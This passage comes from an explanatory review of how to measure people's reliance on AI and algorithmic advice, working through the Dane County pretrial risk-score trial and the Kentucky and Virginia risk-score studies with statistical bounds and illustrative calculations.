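For participants who gave a first answer, Li and colleagues discarded the sets of weights that contradicted it. They estimated one δ for advice that confirmed the answer and another for advice that opposed it. For participants who saw only an explanation, the researchers estimated how much attention shifted to the highlighted details.

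The researchers fitted each person's response on half of that person's decisions and predicted the other half, repeating this five times. The comparison methods, which included logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine, predicted final decisions directly.

| Form of assistance | Li and colleagues' framework | Most accurate comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | 80.0% | 76.8% |
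| First answer, then recommendation | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Explanation only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

A model based on the benefits and drawbacks of following the AI reached 73.9%, but it applied only to immediate recommendations. The framework's advantage over logistic regression was greatest when there were few decisions to learn from, as expected, since the framework starts with information about how people in general decide.

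These percentages are for aided decisions. The average model was 67.3% accurate on unaided decisions. In the example where nobody used the advice, a model with that accuracy would produce a false over-reliance rate of about 17%. Someone who always follows the AI is perfectly predictable once the advice is known, so the higher accuracy on aided decisions does not make the inferred unaided choices more credible.

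The model also has no unaided decisions from the people who saw immediate recommendations. If one of them agrees with the AI unusually often, the framework attributes this to a large δ, although the person may judge diabetes much as the AI does. This matters for one of the main findings, that immediate advice had more influence on people with top scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Li and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed how accurate the AI was. Another possible explanation is that they were better at the task, and so more likely to reach the same answers as an accurate AI on their own. Among participants who gave a first answer, the influence of opposing advice did not differ significantly between high and low scorers, which fits the second explanation.

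Other models predict aided decisions without estimating the unaided choice. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) assumes that people move between three hidden levels of trust, and predicts whether they will accept the next recommendation. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses a small neural network to predict the final decision from the case, the advice and the explanation. These models may predict agreement well, but they cannot separate agreement from reliance.

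### Predicting judges from their records

Courts keep long records of individual decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used bail records to study whether machine learning could improve on judges' decisions. They faced the problem of selective labels, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. A model that predicts the judge's choice avoids this problem, because courts record whether the judge released or detained each defendant. Researchers face the problem again when they want to know which advice was wrong.

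Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested whether models of individual judges predict rulings better than a general model. The data were 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained 13 models, each on a few hundred rulings by a single judge, and the general model on more than 9,000 rulings by other judges.

The results are more mixed than Zambrano's conclusion that the single-judge models were consistently better. In the second of two runs with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, the general model had an accuracy of about 87.5%, and the single-judge models ranged from 84.5% to 93.7%. Only seven of the 13 single-judge models had higher accuracy than the general model, though 11 had a higher F1 score, which here gives the three outcomes equal weight. Each model was tested on its own judges'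 cases, so some single-judge models may have had easier cases. For measuring reliance, the relevant comparison is between a personal and a general model on the same judge's cases.

Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from the written rulings, including whether each parent was fit to care for the child. Judges may describe the facts in a way that supports their conclusion, which would make rulings look more predictable than they were beforehand. AI advice could also affect how a judge describes the facts, and the "unaided" prediction would then partly reflect the advice. Researchers should therefore use only details recorded before the advice appeared.

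*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* discusses predicting rulings before the hearing, using half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges. It treats early predictability as a possible sign that a judge is giving little weight to the facts. If so, prediction would work best for the judges who pay least attention to individual cases. It may also be illegal in France, where the law prohibits reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with pseudonyms.

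### Estimating when a person is likely to be right

A model of someone's decisions can also estimate how often that person is right on a given kind of case. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) fits a decision tree to a person's answers and lets the person correct its rules. It then applies the rules to similar cases with known answers. If the rules are right on seven of ten cases, the person's estimated chance of being right is 70%. If the AI's advice on a yes-or-no question is wrong, the person has an estimated 30% chance of giving the same wrong answer without the advice.

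The tree's mispredictions also affect this estimate. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and the tree reproduces 80% of their choices, with its errors unrelated to theirs. The tree will then be right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The person would be expected to match wrong advice 26% of the time without seeing it, instead of 10%, which could hide over-reliance. Asking people to inspect and revise their rules may also change how they decide.

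### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers have recently tried using language models as "digital twins", giving a model a record of someone's answers and using it to predict how that person would answer new questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset of more than two thousand people, with 500 background questions and 88 questions to predict for each person, but cautions that broad coverage alone does not make a twin faithful.

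A person's record sometimes adds very little to the accuracy of predictions. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), average accuracy for individuals was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographic information only and 0.629 with random guessing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of personality questionnaire answers often stayed close to the population average, which can give a low average error without capturing anything about the individual. Personal data helped more in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), where accuracy in predicting people's ratings rose from 24–39% to the low or mid 40s, still too low for a prediction to replace a person's unrecorded answer.

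A test should therefore compare each twin with the same language model given no personal record. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes this control. It scores a judge's past opinions on 14 questions of legal philosophy and combines the scores into a profile. It then measures how much the profile improves predictions of the judge's rulings when the language model is not given the judge's identity.

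*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another score for twins, their accuracy divided by the person's own consistency over two weeks. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin predicts 80% correctly, the score is a perfect 1.0. This is a fair way to judge the twin, but its errors on the other 20% of answers would still create false reliance, so the correction must use raw accuracy.

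Language models' answers can also be far too uniform, which makes repeated runs of one model a poor substitute for a group of unaided physicians. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared models with a panel of physicians on 25 cases. The physicians' median disagreement, measured as entropy, was 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 72% to 28% on a two-option question. Each model gave almost the same answer every time, and the study found no evidence that its answers varied more on the cases that divided the physicians.

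### Changes between training and use

The correction works only if the model makes the same kinds of error on aided cases as on the held-out ones. Suppose the new cases are harder, so that people deciding alone would match wrong advice in 40% of them instead of 30%. Even if the model is still 80% accurate, the share of cases where it predicts that a person would differ from the advice but they would match it unaided rises from 10% to 14% of all cases predicted to differ. Correcting with the old 10% then gives an apparent over-reliance rate of 5% even when the advice has no effect. Old cases can also be unrepresentative if developers used them to train the AI, because it may make unusually few errors on them.

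A change in information can be harder to detect. If a hospital introduces a better blood test in the same month as its AI, doctors will diagnose some patients they would previously have missed. The AI may recommend the same diagnoses, so comparing the doctors' decisions with predictions from a model trained on old records will make the test's effect look like an effect of the advice. Information that the model never had, such as how a defendant behaves in court, is less of a problem if judges have always used it in the same way, because the resulting errors also appear when the model is tested on held-out decisions.

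People's habits change too. A judge may become stricter after a well-publicised crime, a doctor may adopt a new guideline, and using the AI may change how people decide without it. To see how quickly predictions become outdated, researchers can train the model on older records and test it on the last year before the AI was introduced. Splitting the records at random mixes old and new decisions, which hides the loss of accuracy over time.

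Even that test cannot detect a change that begins when the AI is introduced. To detect one, researchers need new unaided decisions from the same period as the aided ones, either from colleagues without access to the AI or on cases where the system withholds its advice. In the earlier example, among cases where the advice was wrong and the model predicted a different unaided choice, 29% of aided decisions matched the advice. With the old m0 of 10%, the corrected over-reliance rate for these cases was 21%. If m0 is 14% in the new unaided decisions, the rate falls to 17%.

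## A randomised trial of pretrial risk scores in Dane County

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew the correct answer to every case, which is rarely possible in court. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Raji and Liu used for their simulation, shows how much researchers can still learn about a judge's use of advice.

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a short hearing and chooses between two main forms of release. A signature bond requires a signed promise to return to court, while cash bail requires a deposit before release. Neither choice determines whether the person leaves jail. Some people pay the bail and go home, and some with signature bonds stay in custody because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

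The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula that uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It is much simpler than a modern AI system. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

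*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not see which number came next, so the assignment was effectively random. For the odd-numbered cases, there is a record of both the judge's unaided decision and the recommendation the judge did not see. This source of unaided decisions ended with the trial. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

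### What the rise in agreement means

The main published analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). It covers interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. The following counts come from a 2024 preprint of the paper.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
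|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the PSA was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of the hidden cases, but these departures were not overrides, because the judge could not see the recommendation. More than nine tenths of the agreement with the PSA shown would have occurred without it.

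The 5.6 points are a net effect. Under the one-direction assumption, the PSA changed about 19% of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from it. Without that assumption, the totals are consistent with any switch rate from 19% to 100%.

When the PSA recommended cash bail, showing it to the judge raised the use of cash bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended a signature bond, showing it raised the use of signature bonds from 85% to 89%, though chance could explain that smaller increase. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the PSA's influence doesn't show in the overall rate of cash bail, which was 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it. Imai and colleagues looked at the overall pattern of decisions and found little effect.

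### Outcomes that nobody observes

Whether the additional agreement was good or bad depends on which recommendations were correct. The PSA predicts what people will do if released, so Ben-Michael and colleagues judge its recommendations against what people would do if released. If the outcome of interest is a new arrest, cash bail is correct for someone who would be arrested again if released on a signature bond, and wrong otherwise.

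Court records eventually show how people given signature bonds behaved. For people given cash bail, nobody observes what would have happened on a signature bond, even if they paid and went home. This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. Analysing only the people with signature bonds does not solve it, because the PSA may change who receives one. If the PSA leads the judge to set cash bail for more high-risk defendants, arrests among people with signature bonds will fall, even if many of the new cash bail decisions were unnecessary.

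The trial's researchers have dealt with the missing outcomes in two ways. Imai and colleagues make assumptions strong enough to estimate them, while Ben-Michael and colleagues look for a question they can answer from the observed outcomes alone.

### Sorting defendants by how they would behave

Imai and colleagues first consider a choice between release and detention. They sort defendants into three groups by what would happen under each decision.

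| Group | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Risky | New arrest | New arrest |

These are principal strata, like the response types described earlier, but they depend on the defendant's behaviour instead of the judge's. A helpful score would lead the judge to detain fewer safe defendants and more preventable ones. Detention would not prevent the arrest of risky defendants, so whether the score should lead the judge to detain more of them is a question of values.

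The analysis needs four main assumptions:

1. Chance decides which cases come with a PSA.
2. The PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's bail decision.
3. A harsher decision never makes a new arrest more likely.
4. Among defendants with the same recorded details, and with the PSA either shown or hidden, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave.

The first three assumptions determine the direction of the effect in each group but not always its size. If we treat cash bail as detention and apply Imai and colleagues' formulas to their counts of new arrests, we find that providing the PSA reduced cash bail among safe defendants by between 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points. Among preventable defendants, it increased cash bail by anywhere from less than 2 to 100 percentage points. These ranges don't include the uncertainty due to chance, which is large enough that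 both effects could be in the opposite direction.

The fourth assumption narrows the answer to a single estimate, but it is the hardest to defend. Defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job, family and time in the community, and the researchers had no record of what they said. If the judge tended to release people with jobs, and those people were less likely to be arrested again, released defendants would be lower-risk than detained defendants with the same criminal record. The third assumption can fail too, for example if someone commits a crime because paying bail left them short of money.

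For the main estimates, Imai and colleagues divided decisions into three levels: a signature bond, bail of up to $1,000, and higher bail. This splits the preventable group in two, depending on how much bail would prevent misconduct. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 6% were easily preventable, 7% were preventable only with higher bail, and 20% were risky. For violent arrests, they estimated that more than 90% were safe.

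Within these groups, the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were some signs that it made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and harsher for higher-risk men. In the raw counts, the share of defendants with signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men. Chance could explain either change. In the model, the gap between men and women did widen by a statistically significant amount in some groups when the outcome was a violent arrest, but only 109 of the 1,891 defendants had one.

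The fourth assumption implies that unrecorded influences on the judge's decision are uncorrelated with unrecorded influences on the defendant's risk. Imai and colleagues checked how the results changed with correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The results were largely similar, although the estimates for women became much less certain at higher correlations. A separate analysis without a model of defendants' behaviour also gave similar results, but it still relied on the fourth assumption. The checks are reassuring if the true correlation is within the range they tried, but the data cannot show whether it is.

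### A known difference between two unknown error rates

Ben-Michael and colleagues drop the third and fourth assumptions. They estimate only how much showing the PSA changes the judge's error rate, not the rate itself. The table below applies their method to Imai and colleagues' counts of new arrests. All percentages are shares of the whole group, including people with cash bail.

| Judge's decision | On a signature bond, the person | Decision is | PSA hidden | PSA shown | Change in points |
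|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Is arrested again | Wrong | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond | Is not arrested again | Correct | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | Would be arrested again | Correct | Unknown | Unknown | +1.1 |
| Cash bail | Would not be arrested again | Wrong | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 |

The last two changes can be calculated even though the percentages behind them are unknown. Let s be the share of defendants who would not be arrested again on a signature bond. Random assignment makes s the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these defendants receives either a signature bond (second row) or cash bail (fourth row), so:

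Unnecessary cash bail, PSA hidden = s − 52.4%

Unnecessary cash bail, PSA shown = s − 53.1%

Subtracting the first line from the second removes s and leaves a fall of 0.7 points. Adding the fall of 1.1 points in signature bonds followed by an arrest gives the total change in the error rate, which is −1.7 points before rounding. In general:

Change in error rate = change in signature bonds followed by an arrest − change in signature bonds not followed by an arrest

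Depending on s, the error rate could be anywhere from 23% to 48% without the PSA and from 21% to 46% with it. But whatever the value of s, the rate in these data is 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA. If unnecessary cash bail is more or less serious than a signature bond followed by an arrest, researchers can multiply the second term by their relative seriousness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for the details of each case, and found no significant effect on the error rate. They called their estimates relatively precise. The simple comparison above has a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +5.5 points. If the PSA only moved decisions towards its recommendations, it changed about 5.6% of them, so it could have changed the error rate by at most about 5.6 points in either direction. The unadjusted interval covers almost all of that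 range. Adjustment may narrow the interval, but the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that the changed decisions were no better than the ones they replaced.

The method still needs the second assumption, that the PSA affects defendants only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this as defendants not knowing whether the judge has seen the PSA, but at least one defendant probably did know. Associated Press (2019) reported a hearing at which a Dane County court commissioner called the decision "a close call", then said he would order a signature bond and go along with the PSA. Hearing this may not change how a person behaves after release, but the PSA could also affect behaviour by prompting the court to add drug testing or monitoring, which the analysis ignores. The commissioner sounds as if he relied on the PSA, though in such a close case he might have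 ordered a signature bond anyway.

### Whether the PSA would do better alone

The PSA alone did not set bail for any group in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues can still put bounds on how its decisions would compare with the judge's. When the PSA and the judge agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

Among the cases where the PSA was hidden from the judge, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour is on record. In another 89 cases, or 9.4% of the group, the judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, so it is unknown whether these people would have been arrested again on a signature bond. The judge was right in every one of these cases if all 89 would have been, and the PSA's recommendation was right in every one if none would have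 been. The difference between the judge's error rate and the PSA's therefore has a range about 19 points wide.

Data from the other group narrow this range. When the judge saw the PSA, she set cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond in only 7.4% of cases, so the behaviour of more people with that recommendation is on record. Because random assignment made the two groups similar, researchers can combine their data, which reduces the width of the range to about 15 points or less. The bounds are narrowest when the judge rarely sets cash bail against a recommendation to release.

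For new arrests, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, without significantly reducing signature bonds followed by an arrest. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. The PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the unaided judge's for non-white defendants. For all defendants together, the judge is preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. At lower ratios the evidence is inconclusive, and it does not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The paper's summary that replacing the judge gives worse performance is therefore too strong for new arrests if the two errors count equally. The 2024 preprint reports clearer results for missed court dates and violent arrests, where the PSA's error rate was significantly higher.

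Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would also have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. This result is evidence that the method can evaluate a system nobody used in the trial. It is weaker evidence that language models in general are too harsh, because Llama 3 is well behind current ones.

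They then looked for when showing the PSA would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were relatively high and the violence flag was on. This rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Whether the judge followed wrong recommendations

A change in the total error rate does not show how the judge responded to wrong advice. In their appendix, Ben-Michael and colleagues split the cases by recommendation and found results similar to the overall results, but they do not report reliance on correct and wrong recommendations separately. Applying their theorem to the cases with each recommendation gives part of the answer. The counts below are invented, with 1,000 cases in each group.

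| Recommendation | Decision and later behaviour | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail (360 cases) | Signature bond, new arrest | 70 | 58 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond, no new arrest | 130 | 112 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 160 | 190 |
| Signature bond (640 cases) | Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 145 |
| Signature bond | Signature bond, no new arrest | 400 | 425 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 100 | 70 |

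A recommendation of cash bail is wrong for someone who would not be arrested again if released on a signature bond. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of such people. When the judge saw the PSA, 112 of them received signature bonds, compared with 130 when the judge did not see it, so 18 more must have received cash bail, as the PSA wrongly recommended.

A recommendation of a signature bond is wrong if the person is then arrested. The records show directly that the judge followed five more of these recommendations with the PSA. Altogether, the judge followed wrong advice in 23 more cases out of 1,000, an increase of 2.3 percentage points. This result does not depend on any assumption about the people who received cash bail.

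The share of wrong recommendations that the judge followed is harder to find, because nobody knows how many recommendations were wrong. Of the 360 recommendations of cash bail, between 130 and 290 were wrong. The upper limit is 290 because 70 of those 360 people were arrested again. By the same reasoning, between 145 and 215 of the 640 recommendations of a signature bond were wrong, so the total is between 275 and 505.

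| | PSA hidden | PSA shown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions matching wrong advice, as a share of all cases | Unknown | Unknown | 2.3 points |
| Decisions matching wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice cases | 41% to 69% | 47% to 74% | 4.6 to 8.4 points |

The over-reliance rate is easier to find for one kind of advice. When the PSA recommends cash bail, the people whose decisions could switch would have received signature bonds without it, so their later behaviour is on record in the group with the hidden PSA. Under the one-direction assumption, the two switch rates are:

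Wrong recommendation of cash bail: (130 − 112) ÷ 130 = 14%

Correct recommendation of cash bail: (70 − 58) ÷ 70 = 17%

Both calculations are possible despite selective labels, but the same calculation is not possible when the PSA recommends a signature bond. In those cases, the people whose decisions could switch would have received cash bail without the PSA, so their behaviour on a signature bond is unknown. When a signature bond recommendation is wrong, the five switches could be out of as few as five people or as many as 75, so the switch rate could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. A trial like this can therefore measure reliance on harsh advice much better than reliance on lenient advice. Without the one-direction assumption, 14% and 17% are only lower limits.

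In the actual Dane County data, the switch rate for all recommendations of cash bail was about 15% under the same assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate the rate separately for correct and wrong recommendations. The results would be imprecise because only 195 people received signature bonds when the hidden recommendation was cash bail. If about 60% of them had no new arrest, the switch rate for wrong recommendations would have a standard error of roughly ten percentage points.

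### How far the results extend

The research papers refer to "the judge", while the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says that court commissioners made the decisions, but in either case very few people made them. The standard errors estimate how much the results might vary with a different set of cases, but not how other judges would respond to the same score. Including many more defendants would not solve this problem.

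For the spillover test, Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions depended on how many cases at the previous hearing date had come with a PSA. Across 274 hearing dates, they found no significant relationship (p = 0.71). But in their simulations, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if moving from no PSAs to all PSAs on the previous date multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It would probably miss smaller effects.

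The interim data include about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the report of the trial's final findings for the county in January 2024. The interim estimates should not be used in place of that report to judge the PSA.

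Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of a correct decision also has a problem. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, including people who would be arrested whatever the judge decided. Cash bail burdens those people without preventing an arrest. *Triage Score*, by some of the same researchers, also accounts for people who would be arrested only if given cash bail. Distinguishing these groups requires knowing how each person would behave under both decisions, which brings back an assumption like Imai and colleagues' fourth. *Triage Score* considers that assumption plausible in a related Utah trial, because the judges there decided from written files that the researchers could also read. In Dane County, lawyers argued in person, and the researchers lacked some of what the judge heard.

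## Risk scores in use in courts and child welfare

Most courts and agencies that adopt a risk score show it in every case from the first day, so, unlike Dane County, they have no group of cases decided without it. Researchers therefore have to find a comparison in ordinary records. Four kinds of comparison are common, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|
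| Decisions before and after adoption | Nothing else changed decisions at the same time |
| Cases just above and just below a score threshold | Nothing else that matters changes at the threshold |
| Judges who receive similar cases | Chance decides which judge gets which case |
| Cases with correct and faulty displayed scores | The fault is unrelated to how people would have decided |

### Before and after adoption

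Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In the version that began in March 2011, a court officer added up points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier missed court date. The officer could tell the judge by phone whether the total meant low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

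The simplest estimate compares all decisions before Kentucky's reform with all decisions after it. The Intercept (2020) describes a study by Megan Stevenson in which the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform. More than half of that increase was gone by early 2016. Judges may have gone back to their old habits, but Kentucky also stopped using this version of the risk formula in mid-2013, so the decline can't be attributed to habit alone.

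In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) improves on this comparison by using high-risk defendants as a control group. If something else made judges more lenient in June 2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among high-risk defendants from the change among the rest. Albright applied it to about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, leaving out charges for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of arresting people.

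Before the reform, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The recommendation raised this share by about 15 points, so judges followed it in roughly 46% of cases. In two thirds of those cases, they would have made the same decision without it. Under the one-direction assumption, the switch rate is 15 ÷ 69, or 22%. Without that assumption, the rate could be as high as 67%.

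The effect looks very different depending on how it is expressed. The table gives Albright's estimates for several groups and the switch rate calculated from them under the one-direction assumption.

| Defendants | Lenient decisions before | Increase in points | Relative increase | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | 50% | 22% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 15 | 25% | 37% |
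| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 | 60% | 12% |
| Misdemeanour charge and score of 0 | 66% | 15 | 22% | 43% |

Albright stresses that the relative increase is largest for defendants close to the high-risk threshold, but this is mainly because judges rarely released these defendants without money bail before. The switch rate shows that judges resisted the recommendation most in these cases and accepted it most readily for obviously low-risk defendants.

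The main weakness is the short period before the reform. Albright starts in March 2011 because Kentucky changed the formula that month, which leaves less than three months to check whether the two groups were already trending differently. The study measures only average influence over the first two years. It does not separate correct recommendations from wrong ones, although researchers could use court records to count the extra wrong recommendations that judges followed, as in the Dane County calculation.

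The average effect can also differ between groups of defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in a summary of research on judges and algorithms that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing. They scored people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended diversion from jail or prison for those with low scores. They also scored sex offenders, for whom a high score allowed a longer recommended sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after scoring began.

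For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on both the chance of incarceration and the length of sentences was close to zero. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, so the average did not reflect the scores' influence, just as the overall rate of cash bail did not in Dane County. For sex offenders, sentences became shorter on average, although the policy was designed to allow longer ones.

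Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason may be that judges considered more than the risk of reoffending. Young people have a high risk of reoffending, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. Counting that decision as a failure to follow correct advice assumes that sentences should depend only on the risk of reoffending.

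Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the Kentucky and Virginia reforms had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied widely in how often they followed recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the journal version of the Virginia study, also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. It measures the average influence of the advice and does not report results separately for correct and wrong advice.

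The same comparison works when an agency removes a recommendation. Albright describes a 2024 paper by David Hausman on US immigration detention, in which the release rate fell by half after the software stopped recommending release. The agency changed the risk predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

### Just above and just below a threshold

Kentucky defendants with 13 points on the risk score are almost the same as those with 14, but after June 2011 only those with 13 were recommended for release without money bail. A regression discontinuity design compares decisions on the two sides of such a threshold. It avoids comparing different periods, but it applies only to cases near the threshold.

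In Kentucky, a score of 14 changes the label from "moderate" to "high" as well as changing the recommendation, and people just above that threshold are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, so Albright subtracts the gap in decisions at the threshold before the reform from the gap after it. Albright also checks the result at the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

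| Threshold | Gap in lenient decisions before June 2011 | Gap afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low or moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points (not significant) |

The 6.2 points may still include some effect of the label, because the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright uses the second threshold to estimate how often they had considered it before. There, the old gap was 80% of the new one (7.9 ÷ 9.9), which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. If L is the effect of the label at the upper threshold, then:

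Effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The old gap of 6.5 points limits L to between 0 and 8.1, so the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the threshold, 16% of decisions were lenient, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%. The effect is below 10% when expressed as a switch rate.

Albright's range does not include the uncertainty in the 80%, which comes from a noisy comparison with less than three months of earlier data. If judges had used the levels in only about half of cases, the range would extend to zero. Better evidence that the recommendation had its own effect comes from people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a label that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points.

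In Virginia, nonviolent offenders whose risk scores just qualified them for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

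These thresholds let researchers compare one recommendation with another, but not with unaided decisions. Suppose that judges without a score would incarcerate 60% of the offenders near the threshold. If they incarcerate 57% of those recommended for diversion and 63% of the rest, each recommendation has moved decisions by 3 points. The same 6-point gap would appear if the recommendation for diversion lowered the rate by 6 points and the other recommendation had no effect. The gap therefore shows that the advice matters, but not how far either group's decisions have moved from D(0).

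Stevenson and Doleac also measured the gap separately for different judges. This measures a judge's responsiveness better than the share of recommendations followed, because a judge who ignores the score should show no gap, however often they agree with it. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores increased racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities did increase in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

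### How a recommendation can make a mistake less costly

In Kentucky, recommendations changed judges' decisions even though most judges seem to have already known the defendant's risk level. Albright suggests that the recommendations protected judges from blame. Advice is usually thought to work by changing what people believe, as when a judge releases a defendant after learning that he is low-risk.

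In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected cost of two choices:

Cost of leniency = chance of misconduct × blame for the mistake

Cost of money bail = chance that the person stays in jail × cost of jailing them

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and the blame for having released him would be a loss of 10 units to the judge. Leniency then has an expected loss of 2 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units, its expected loss is 1.5, so the judge requires money. Suppose the state then recommends leniency, so the judge can point to the law if something goes wrong. If that lowers the blame to 7 units, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4 and the judge chooses it, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20%.

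Judges who follow a recommendation to protect themselves, rather than because they believe it, are still relying on it. But teaching them to recognise a bad prediction may do little. Two systems with identical predictions can also have different effects if only one tells the judge what to do.

Some evidence from other courts suggests that fear of blame affects how judges use risk scores. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. The researchers suggest that sex offenders' sentences may have fallen because low scores protected judges from political criticism. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges facing re-election, found that they followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and returned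 to normal soon afterwards. That fits a fear of blame, but judges who became harsher with everyone before an election would also match more detention recommendations, even without looking at them. The study therefore shows that adherence changed, but not necessarily that judges' reliance on the recommendations did.

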